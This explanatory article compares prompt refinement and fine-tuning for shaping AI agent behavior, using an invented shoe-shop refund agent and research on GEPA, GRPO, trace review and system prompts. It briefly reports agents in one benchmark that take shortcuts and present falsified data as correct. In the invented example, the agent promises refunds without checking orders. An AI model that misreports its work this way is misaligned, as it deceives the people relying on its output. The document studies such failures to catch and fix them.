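# Iterative prompt refinement and fine-tuning as ways of shaping agent behavior

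## What a prompt edit changes and what fine-tuning changes

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model produces text, some of which calls tools such as a search engine or an order database. The software feeds the results back, and the model continues until it has finished the task. Developers can change an agent's behavior in two main ways. They can edit the text and settings around the model, or they can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Iterative prompt refinement means editing in repeated rounds and testing after each one.

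A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before any user message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) ranks it above the user's messages, so if the system prompt forbids copyrighted content, the model should refuse a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi. An agent usually has much more text than this, including descriptions of its tools, instruction files that it reads at the start of a job, notes saved from earlier sessions, and default settings. All of this text, together with the system prompt, makes up the agent configuration. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses "context" for everything the model has as input when it generates text, counted in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) estimates that one token is roughly 0.75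 English words.

A model's weights are numbers, typically billions of them, that are set during training. The model uses them to turn its input into a probability for each possible next token. A prompt edit changes only the input, while fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore how the model calculates those probabilities.

### The refinement loop, with a refund agent

In an invented example, an online shoe shop runs a support agent whose whole system prompt is "You are a friendly support agent. Do everything you can to leave the customer satisfied." The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, and the agent has a tool for looking up orders. An employee pulls forty of last week's conversations and reads the trace of each one, which records the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and replies. The agent promised a refund in eleven conversations, and in seven of those it never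 looked up the order. One of those seven customers had owned the boots for five months.

The employee adds two sentences to the prompt. The agent must look up the order before it mentions a refund, and it may offer one only within 30 days of delivery; otherwise it should pass the case to a colleague. She then runs the agent again on the same forty customer requests. Each complete run on one task is called a rollout. Unfounded promises drop from seven to one, but the agent now passes three customers with valid claims to a colleague, because they gave no order number and the lookup failed. She adds a line about asking for the number and runs the forty requests again.

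This refinement loop consists of inspecting outputs, revising the configuration and evaluating again. With four thousand conversations instead of forty, the shop would probably use a judge, a language model that scores each output against a written standard. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial for developers, describes such a loop. People or a judge rate a baseline agent, then new prompts are tested and scored until the combined score passes a threshold (0.8 in the tutorial's example) or the loop reaches its retry limit. The version that passes becomes the next baseline. If the retries run out first, after ten for instance, engineers get an alert. The tutorial's subtitle calls this "retraining", an unfortunate word because the loop rewrites prompts without changing the model's weights. A program called a prompt optimizer can also write the revisions.

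### Training the weights instead

Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation. The shop would collect, say, five hundred customer messages and pair each with a reply that a good employee wrote. The training program goes through each reply token by token and adjusts the weights a little so that the model gives the employee's token a higher probability. Formally, it minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

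where x is the customer's message, y_t is the t-th token of the employee's reply, y_{<t} is the part of the reply before it, and θ stands for the weights. Nobody has to write down the 30-day rule. The model may pick it up from the pattern of the examples, or it may pick up something that merely went along with the rule in those five hundred cases, such as refusing refunds on boots.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example replies. The model generates its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with higher reward more likely. The shop could give a reward of 1 when the agent checked the order and kept to the policy, and 0 otherwise. A rollout with thirty tool calls still yields only one number, which doesn't show which call went wrong. This is one reason RL needs so many rollouts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025),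 which introduces a prompt optimizer of the same name, puts the typical requirement for a new task at tens of thousands of rollouts.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL method that Agrawal and colleagues compare with their optimizer, scores each output against other outputs for the same task. The model attempts one task G times and earns rewards r_1 to r_G. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

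$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the refund agent handles one customer four times and follows the policy once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The good attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each bad one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the good attempt and lowers it for the others, within a limit on how much a single update can change. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that customer, so GRPO depends on tasks that the model gets right some of the time.

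### One objective, two sets of variables

Prompt refinement and fine-tuning look like different crafts, but Agrawal and colleagues write them as a single optimization problem. Their system Φ has one or more language-model modules, plus ordinary code that decides which module runs when. Each module has a prompt and a set of weights. Π is the collection of all the prompts and Θ the collection of all the weights. A task is a pair (x, m), where x is the input and m is whatever the scorer needs, for example the right answer or a rubric. A metric μ gives the system's output a score from 0 to 1. The goal is

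$$\langle \Pi^*, \Theta^* \rangle = \arg\max_{\Pi,\,\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\, m)\,\big]$$

or, in words, the prompts and weights with the highest expected score over 𝒯, the distribution of tasks that the system will face. Prompt refinement holds Θ fixed and searches over Π. Fine-tuning usually holds Π fixed and searches over Θ, though a developer can do both, in turn or together. Agrawal and colleagues count instructions and worked examples as part of the prompt. Tool descriptions and memory fit the same scheme if Π stands for all the editable text.

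For the shoe shop, 𝒯 is next year's customers, and nobody can average over those. Developers instead average over tasks they already have, so the choice of tasks matters a good deal. The employee used the same forty conversations to write her revisions and to test them. A more careful procedure splits the tasks into three sets: one for reading and revising, a validation set for choosing between prompt versions, and a held-out test set. Because the test set plays no part in writing or choosing the prompt, it gives a fairer estimate of how the agent will do with new customers.

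Overfitting is improvement on the examples or reviewers used for tuning that does not carry over to others. If the employee had added a line about customers who mention a wedding, because one of the forty did, her score would have gone up but next year's service would hardly have changed. The scorer can also cause overfitting. If the judge happens to favor apologetic replies, the search will find prompts that produce them. A search over Θ against a finite sample runs the same risk as a search over prompts.

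### Access, speed, reversal and running cost

Anyone who can edit the configuration can change Π, but changing Θ requires having the weights or using a vendor that sells fine-tuning as a service. Agrawal and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest or best-performing models is not possible for many applications. Access to Π has limits too. Neumann and colleagues describe a chain of authority with the model developer's rules at the top, the deploying company's prompt below them and the user's settings at the bottom. The shoe shop writes only one layer of that text and may never see the layers above it.

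A text edit takes effect as soon as the new prompt is in use. In July 2025 xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within a week, as Neumann and colleagues document from the company's public change log. On 9 July xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a similar line. On 15 July it removed a passage that permitted vulgarity and added a rule that answers must not rest on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. xAI could not have retrained the model that often, and its testing probably did not keep pace with the edits either. Neumann and colleagues remark that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their system prompts, and deleting a line only to add a similar one three days later looks like trial and error on the public.

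Prompts can also supply facts that are too recent to be in the training data. Copes notes in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* that the published prompt for Claude Opus 5 lists events from after the model's knowledge cutoff of May 2026.

Editing a prompt cannot remove a tendency from the weights. The system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a rule against mentioning goblins, trolls, raccoons and similar creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI reportedly added it after users noticed a fixation on goblins (RC Trust, *Understanding the secret commands behind AI*, 2026). The rule may well work, but it doesn't change the weights, so if the habit came from training, deleting the rule could bring it back.

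A developer can undo a prompt edit by restoring the old text, and can remove one sentence while keeping the rest. Fine-tuning can't be undone selectively in this way. The developer has to go back to a saved copy of the old weights, which discards everything the model learned in the training run, including any changes the developer wanted to keep. Prompts are also easier to inspect, because anyone who has a prompt can read it, unlike weights, but not all companies publish theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full text of Grok's prompts and Anthropic published those of its chat products (without the tool descriptions), while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing for their frontier systems.

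A prompt also adds to an agent's running cost, because the model has to process it on every call and the agent makes a new call after each tool result. The employee's refund rule comes to perhaps fifty tokens, which is negligible. A prompt of 20,000 words is about 27,000 tokens, so a task with twenty calls uses more than half a million tokens of input, not counting the customer's messages. Vendors offer caching, which stores the processed form of a repeated opening and makes it cheaper and faster to reuse. As Copes points out, the cached text still takes up just as much of the context window, the limit on how much a model can read at once. Behavior that fine-tuning has put into the weights needs no such text in the prompt, although the training costs money up front.

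### How long deployed system prompts have become

A 20,000-word prompt is realistic. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Most are leaks or reconstructions whose accuracy nobody has confirmed. The token column below converts their average word counts to tokens at 0.75 words per token.

| Type of agent | Prompts | Mean words | Approximate tokens |
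|---|---|---|---|
| App builder | 18 | 7,153 | 9,500 |
| Chat assistant | 155 | 5,630 | 7,500 |
| Autonomous agent | 22 | 4,590 | 6,100 |
| Coding agent | 108 | 3,878 | 5,200 |
| Narrow or embedded assistant | 99 | 1,368 | 1,800 |
| Search or research assistant | 5 | 989 | 1,300 |

The standard deviation is larger than the mean in every group except the last, so a few very long prompts raise the averages. The prompt for Cowork, an Anthropic agent, is 34,900 words long.

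Patsakis and colleagues compared the prompts Anthropic publishes for five Claude models with leaked versions. The published prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, the leaked version contains 76% to 94% of the published text's five-word sequences, so it is plausible that the leaks are real and that the roughly 17,000 extra words are mostly instructions for tools. Across the whole collection, an automatic classifier put about 58% of the words under tools and procedures and about 5% under safety policy. These shares are rough because the classifier labeled only 35 of 48 passages correctly in a check.

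Press figures fall in the same range. Kevin Schaul wrote about hidden system prompts for the Washington Post in 2026, and in.gr's *Οδηγίες συστήματος*, a Greek news report that draws on the Post, gives lengths of 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) gave 16,739 words for Claude and 2,218 for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both sets of figures include prompts extracted by one hobbyist, Ásgeir Thor Johnson, whose archive is also the largest of the four collections that Patsakis and colleagues merged.

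Copes attributes the length to a familiar pattern in which something goes wrong, someone adds a rule, and the rule later gets an exception. The shoe shop's prompt grew this way over two rounds. Anthropic staff had a few hundred written standing instructions for agents in July 2025 and 8,500 a year later, according to a company report quoted in *Anthropic Wrote 8,500 Rules for Its AI* (Illingworth, 2026).

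Prompts do not always grow, though. By Copes's count, the published prompt for Claude Opus 5 has about 3,200 words, fewer than the prompts for the previous two Opus models. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic deleted over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its more advanced models. Copes adds that Anthropic found no clear drop on its coding tests. Most of the deleted text therefore had little effect that those tests could measure, though rules about something other than coding performance could still have mattered.

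## Inspecting an agent's outputs

Developers need evidence of what an agent is doing wrong before they change its prompt, and most of that evidence comes from reading traces. Researchers who study agent failures have borrowed grounded theory from the social sciences, a method in which people read material without fixed categories and derive categories from their notes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adapts the method for developers, who take traces from the system they run, read each one from the request to the final state, write open-ended notes, mark the first failure that changed the agent's chances of success, and then group the notes into roughly five to ten themes.

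### From a pile of traces to a list of faults

The choice of traces limits what the reader can conclude. If the shoe shop's employee reads only conversations that ended in a complaint, she will find faults quickly, but she can't tell how common they are. She will also miss the customer who wrongly got a refund and went away happy. A random sample lets her estimate rates. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws in code that agents had repaired, reports reading traces until two consecutive batches of 50 produced no new kind of failure.

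She should also read the whole trace. The refund agent's unfounded promises would have looked the same to a customer as the ones it had checked, and only the tool calls showed which were which.

Marking the first error matters because an early mistake affects everything after it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has an example in which a bad plan leads to four visible defects. Adding a prompt rule for each defect would not improve the plan. To check whether a step caused the later defects, a reader can ask whether they would have appeared if that step had gone right. Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) marked every failure in a trace and then picked the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. This rule seems better for long runs, where an agent may mistype a search and fix it a step later without affecting the outcome. The reviewers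 in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gave each of 263 failed runs a primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supported, and used secondary labels for later lapses, such as carrying a known failure forward.

Models can do part of this reading. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment-banking tasks, one model call found and described the earliest clearly wrong step in each failed trace. People reviewed clusters of these descriptions and wrote rules for what belonged in each category, which another model call then applied. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) automated the coding with a system called AutoTraceGT. Its explanation of failure, that agents stop taking in feedback from their environment and keep repeating an early error, largely matched that of experts who had hand-coded about 500 traces on each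 of three benchmarks. A system can match experts on the general explanation and still mislabel individual traces, and people are not fully consistent either. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, two raters classified each reported failure as real, partly real or a false alarm, and they agreed on 28 of 35.

### Prompt, tool or model

Suppose the employee reads 100 randomly chosen conversations a month later and finds 20 failures. In nine, the lookup tool found no order because the customer had typed a hash sign before the number. In seven, the customer wanted another size, but the agent, whose prompt does not mention exchanges, started a refund. In the remaining four, the agent had both the delivery date and the 30-day rule but miscounted the days.

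All twenty failures could be labeled "wrong refund decision". *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, warns that the same visible error can have very different causes, and distinguishes misuse of information, limits of capability and conditions in the environment. To find the cause, it helps to check what information the model had when it went wrong. The cases with exchanges suggest a gap in the prompt, and those with hash signs suggest a fault in the tool. In the miscounted cases no information was missing, so the problem is probably in the model itself. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* has a similar category for behavior that the agent left out even though someone had already described it to the agent.

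The employee can rerun the four miscounted cases several times. If the agent usually gets them right, clearer wording may be enough. If it fails every time, more text probably won't help, but the shop could have the lookup tool return the number of days since delivery so the model doesn't have to count. Fine-tuning is also an option, but it is expensive for four cases in a hundred. The number of errors of each kind isn't enough to decide which to fix first, because a failed lookup annoys a customer, while a miscount may cost the shop a pair of boots.

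Will Larson describes a looser version of this practice in *Building an internal agent*, an account of the agents his company runs for its staff. The most valuable source of improvements has been responding to feedback, which includes skimming the workflows every day to see how well the agents are working for people. The prompts are in shared Notion documents, most of which anyone at the company can edit. An agent's Slack messages and Jira comments link to the prompt behind them, so a colleague who spots a bad answer can open the prompt directly. Larson intended each workflow's owners to do most of the refining, but in practice they rank second to the daily skimming as a source of improvements. A central team maintains the skills, which many workflows share, and revises them by using Claude on logs from the monitoring service Datadog.

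The company's dashboards count runs, errors, tool calls and how often each skill loads. They don't record whether a run did what the person wanted, and Larson says evaluating each run is the necessary next step. He gives no figures for how much any of this improved the agents. His account is still a useful description of ordinary practice, in which somebody reads a lot of conversations and fixes what looks wrong.

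### Criteria that form during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people partly make up their standards for judging outputs as they read them. The study recruited nine industry practitioners who had built products on language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. Its instructions said not to extract hashtags as entities. Participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble automatic checks for these outputs with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs good or bad, and selects the checks that best match those marks.

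The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another wondered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output despite not thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

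Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on criteria with more time, because they were fitting the criteria to the outputs in front of them. The study is small, though. Most participants worked on a task the researchers supplied, and none had time for many rounds. The outputs were also short answers, and someone reading long agent traces may find more reasons to change their mind, or may get tired.

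Relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" could mean the participants learned that the original rule was stricter than anyone needed. It could also be a reaction to these particular outputs, with participants lowering their standard to match what the model already did. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question. Its domain experts used professional knowledge to write detailed criteria after reading the prompt but before seeing any output, so people can form some criteria without grading. The paper leaves open how much of the later change was genuine drift and how much was a response to specific features of the outputs.

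There is good evidence that reaction is part of it. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, watched 15 practitioners at IBM refine criteria for an AI judge over six tasks and 131 evaluations. When participants scored outputs one at a time, the most common change, at 37%, was to make a definition more specific. Criteria became so narrow that they suited the summaries of one article and failed on summaries of others. Some participants changed their own expected answers to match the judge, often after reading its explanation. That might be learning when the judge is right, but it also means that agreement between a person and a judge can rise without the judge getting any better. (Participants also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an inclusive party invitation should name every holiday or none.)

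Standards can also rise slowly, without any one output causing it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs of models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same voter, although the study identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters were not harsher just after seeing a strong model, so the immediate contrast between outputs doesn't explain the trend. General experience with better AI might explain it. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

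Some apparent drift is just inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Individual ratings were so noisy that only a shift of more than about 4.4 points would count as a real change of mind. The weight researchers put on originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable.

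None of these studies cleanly separates learning from reaction. A direct test would have reviewers apply their revised criteria to new outputs, from other tasks and other models, and check whether they still agree with those criteria. A reviewer who changes a criterion partway through a set of traces should regrade the earlier ones, or the counts will mix two standards.

### What a reflector should read

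In a prompt optimizer, a model called the reflector inspects the agent's outputs. It reads a few traces and writes a revised prompt. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) tested which examples the reflector should get. They used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, for both the tasks and the reflection, on five datasets covering mathematics, science, question answering and instruction following.

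Each search ran for 20 rounds. In each, the model answered 20 training questions using the current prompt, the program drew five groups of three from the results, and the reflector wrote one revision per group. In most conditions, a revision went on to the full validation set only if it beat the old prompt on the three examples it was based on. The program kept the prompt with the best validation score, and Zhou and Cheng then ran it three times on a held-out test set. The table gives gains in percentage points over the starting prompt, which averaged 45.9%. The last column averages the four datasets other than LiveBench-Math.

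| Evidence and selection | Mean gain, five datasets | LiveBench-Math | Mean of other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 33.7 | 1.5 |
| Balanced mix of failures and successes | 7.5 | 28.2 | 2.3 |
| Rounds with and without examples, alternating | 5.2 | 12.6 | 3.3 |
| Random examples, reflector asked to write down domain knowledge | 4.6 | 12.9 | 2.6 |
| No examples, revisions tested on three | 4.5 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
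| Random examples, domain knowledge forbidden | 3.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Random examples | 3.6 | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| Random examples, a judge picks the revision | 2.2 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| No examples, no three-example test | 1.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

Reading only failures ranks first overall, but nearly all of its lead comes from one mathematics dataset, and it ranks sixth on the other four. On the science questions it lowered the agent's score by 3.1 points, because the new prompt broke 19.6% of the answers that had been right and fixed 26.4% of the smaller number that had been wrong. Showing the reflector some successes as well did not reliably protect right answers. On LiveBench-Math, the balanced mix broke 25% of them, compared with 7.5% for failures only.

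A reflector that saw no examples did about as well as one that saw random examples, as long as the program tested the reflector's revisions. Without that test and the requirement that revisions be improvements, the gain fell from 4.5 points to 1.4. For this model, checking revisions seems to have mattered at least as much as reading the examples behind them.

These rankings are fragile because Zhou and Cheng ran only one search per condition and dataset, with one model. The starting prompt got 34% right on LiveBench-Math, so a random group of three initially contained about two failures. The difference between that and a group of only failures seems unlikely to explain the full 20-point advantage for pure failures, so luck may account for some of it. The tasks were also single questions rather than long agent runs, whose traces contain much more for a reflector to find.

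### What inspection misses

Rare failures usually stay out of a small sample. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen traces contain none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, an employee who reads a sample of 40 has a 67% chance of missing it. She would need to read 299 traces for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a week with 4,000 conversations, that failure would affect about 40 customers. Small samples can also lead people to overreact to the failures they do see. Shankar and colleagues discuss earlier research which found that people new to prompting over-generalized from single failures and threw out potentially good prompts.

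Other failures appear in the sampled outputs but look correct. *BankerToolBench* describes agents that take a shortcut and present falsified data as logically correct, and the code in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* passed its tests but still had security flaws. Presentation can also sway human readers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers found them more credible when they came with several references, and were more satisfied with denser answers. To catch these failures, somebody has to do the tedious work of comparing the answer with the tool results in the trace or with the original documents.

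Even careful reading can't reveal how the agent behaves in situations missing from the sample. The shop's forty conversations came from one ordinary week, and perhaps none of those customers wrote in Polish or tried to trick the agent into a refund. A revision can also create failures that could not have appeared in earlier traces. The agent passed the three customers with valid claims to a colleague only because the employee had told it to look up every order first.

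## Revising the prompt, by hand and by optimizer

After sorting the twenty failures by cause, the shoe shop's employee has to decide what to change. The seven customers who wanted another size revealed a gap in the prompt, so she could add a rule about exchanges. She could also reword the original instruction to do everything possible to leave the customer satisfied, since it may well push the agent toward refunds. A new rule would compete with that instruction, whereas adding "within the shop's policies" to the instruction would remove the conflict.

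She could delete the sentence, but that is risky when nobody remembers why it is there. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) cites a study in which practitioners failed to document 78% of their prompt changes.

A rule can include its reason. "Pass exchanges to a colleague" covers only exchanges. Adding "because you can't see what is in stock" gives the model some basis for also referring customers who ask when the brown boots will be back.

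Examples can convey things that are hard to put into a rule, such as how to refuse without sounding curt. On nine reasoning tasks that Singhal and colleagues used, GPT-4o averaged 71% with a plain prompt and 83% with one containing three worked examples. The examples spelled out their reasoning, so some of the gain may come from getting the model to work step by step.

Some fixes belong outside the system prompt. To fix the order numbers typed with a hash sign, the employee could add "digits only" to the lookup tool's description, which the model reads when it fills in the call, or a programmer could make the tool strip the sign. A setting that blocks refunds until a lookup has succeeded would enforce the lookup rule in code, whereas the sentence in the prompt only makes a lookup likely.

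### A narrow edit and a general one

Suppose that all seven exchange customers had boots that were too small. The employee drafts two possible rules:

- **Narrow:** "If a customer's boots are too small and they ask for a larger size, do not start a refund. Pass the case to a colleague."
- **General:** "Start a refund only when the customer wants their money back. If you can't tell what they want, ask. Pass every other request to a colleague."

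Either rule should fix all seven cases, so those cases can't show which is better. The following week, a customer asks to swap black sandals for blue ones. The narrow rule doesn't apply, so the agent probably starts a refund as before. Under the general rule, the agent correctly passes the request to a colleague. But when another customer asks how to clean suede, the agent following the general rule passes that on too, although it could have answered. The general rule needs to be limited to requests to return or replace something. Its author would notice this only by testing the rule on requests unrelated to the original failures.

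### Earlier prompt optimizers

A prompt optimizer automates writing and testing prompts. APE (2022) had a model generate many instructions and kept the ones that scored best, without working out why they did better. OPRO (2023) showed the model a history of earlier attempts before it wrote the next prompt, and Promptbreeder (2023) evolved a population of prompts. TextGrad (2024) added written criticism, which it passes back through the steps of a system roughly as training passes back gradients. MIPROv2 (2024) proposes instructions and worked examples, then looks for a good combination using Bayesian optimization, a statistical method for choosing what to test next. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) argues that early optimizers looked for wording that would draw out what a model already knew, while newer models follow instructions well enough that an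 optimizer can now teach them strategies learned from experience.

### GEPA step by step

GEPA, which outscored GRPO on average in the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, needs a starting prompt, training tasks, a validation set, a scorer and a budget of rollouts. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts. At first the pool contains only the starting prompt, which GEPA scores on every validation task. It then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

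1. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run the parent on a minibatch of three training tasks and record the traces. If the system has several modules, GEPA revises one at a time, in rotation.
3. Score the three rollouts and collect text feedback on each.
4. Give the reflector the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and have it write a new prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score beats the parent's.
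6. Score a surviving prompt on the full validation set and add it to the pool, with a record of its parent.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. An optional step, Merge, combines modules from two lines of descent that have improved different parts of the system. Merge raised the average score by 1.1 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and lowered it by about 2.5 with the smaller Qwen3 8B.

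GEPA differs from a search on scores alone because it also uses text feedback. Many scorers produce useful text while computing a score, such as a compiler's error message, and GEPA passes that text to the reflector. For document-retrieval tasks, the feedback lists the relevant documents the system hasn't yet found. People can also write explanations of their ratings for the reflector to read. The reflector's instructions are to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, since the model may not have that information later. This helps explain why GEPA's prompts are so detailed, but it can also lead the reflector to copy facts that matter only for the training tasks.

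Three tasks make a weak test. Suppose a revision changes nothing, and the model gets each task right half the time under either prompt, independently. The chance that the new prompt scores higher anyway is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\left[\binom{3}{k}\frac{1}{8}\right]^2\right)=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{20}{64}\right)\approx 0.34$$

so about a third of useless revisions would get through. The share is smaller when the model answers a given task the same way every time. The test is still worth having because it is cheap. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, an attempt costs six rollouts, while scoring a surviving prompt on the validation set costs 300. With GEPA's budget of 6,871 rollouts for Qwen3 8B, the pool could gain at most 21 prompts.

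### Choosing a parent from the Pareto front

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise by looking at which prompts score best on individual validation tasks. According to Agrawal and colleagues, an optimizer that always revises the prompt with the best average score often gets stuck, because it uses its budget on small changes to one strategy. The table shows invented scores for three versions of the refund prompt.

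| Prompt | Late return | Exchange | No order number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Prompt C has the worst average but the best score for customers without an order number, so it stays eligible as a parent. It presumably contains something useful that A lacks, and a revision might keep that and fix the rest. Prompt B has a better average than C, but A beats it on every task, so GEPA drops it. The remaining prompts, A and C, form the Pareto front, meaning that no other prompt is at least as good as either of them on every task and better on at least one. GEPA picks between them at random, in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads. A leads two tasks and C leads one, so A has a two-in-three chance of becoming the parent.

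When the scorer gives only 0 or 1, every prompt that solves a task ties for best on it. A prompt then drops off the front only if another prompt solves all the same tasks and at least one more. GEPA runs each prompt once per validation task, so one lucky answer can keep a weak prompt on the front.

Agrawal and colleagues compared rules for choosing which prompt to revise, using Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks and keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. The starting prompts averaged 48.8%. Selecting from the Pareto front raised the average by 12.4 points, always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1, and beam search, which keeps the four best prompts, raised it by 5.1. On a benchmark of precise formatting instructions, always revising the best prompt ended 6.5 points below the starting prompt. The Pareto rule came first on all four benchmarks, but the size of its advantage is uncertain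 because the comparison gives only one score per rule and benchmark.

### A starting prompt and its replacement

The HotpotQA system searches once with the user's question, summarizes what it found, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for the second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It did not indicate that a search had already happened or what the second one was for.

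GEPA's replacement prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini is several hundred words long. According to the prompt, the first search usually finds documents about one part of the question, and the new query should target the missing documents instead of paraphrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". MIPROv2's prompt for the same step has a short instruction followed by worked examples. The system's test score rose from 38% to 69% with GEPA's new prompts for all its modules, compared with 58% with MIPROv2's prompts.

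Most of GEPA's text describes the job, and someone who knew the system could have written much of it at the start. The 31-point gain therefore partly reflects how little the starting prompt contained.

Gains from revising a prompt can shrink quickly, as they did in a series of prompts for another task. The model had to rewrite private requests so that an outside model could help without learning who the user was. The two-sentence starting prompt scored 82.3 on the validation set. The first rewrite in the series listed what to remove (names, dates, places, web addresses) and scored 91.0. The next two added instructions, such as replacing a university's course code with a general description of the course, and scored 94.4 and 94.7.

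### Editing a playbook entry by entry

GEPA's reflector writes a whole new prompt each time, so it can lose a good rule. Vassilyev and colleagues keep the agent's instructions in a playbook of separate entries. The model that revises the playbook may only add, update or delete entries, which should stop it from making sweeping changes because of a few failures.

Before any edit, a reflector labels each failure as a gap that an edit could fill, random variation between runs, or a task that is too hard for now. Failures from random variation usually lead to no edit. The system keeps a log of what it changed and why, so that it doesn't undo a fix later. It runs each task three times, and if some runs succeed and others fail, it gives the reflector one of each to compare. It repeats failed tasks in later rounds until the agent has passed them several times in a row.

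Vassilyev and colleagues built this on ACE, an earlier method that edits playbooks using one failed trace at a time. They tested their version with two small models as agents and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reflector and editor. AppWorld has coding tasks across several apps, BrowseComp+ has web research tasks, and RewardBench2 has answer-ranking tasks. The figures are percentages on held-out test sets.

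| Test | Agent | Start | GEPA | ACE | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| AppWorld, normal | GPT-5.4 Nano | 81.5 | 76.2 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| AppWorld, challenge | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 62.6 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | GPT-5.4 Nano | 75.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| BrowseComp+ | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
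| BrowseComp+ | GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| RewardBench2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 75.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| RewardBench2 | GPT-5.4 Nano | 67.2 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 69.8 |

GEPA made the agent worse in three of the four comparisons on AppWorld, where the starting instructions already worked fairly well. This fits the idea that rewriting the whole prompt can damage good rules, but GEPA and ACE differ in other ways too, and the researchers ran GEPA on its lightest setting.

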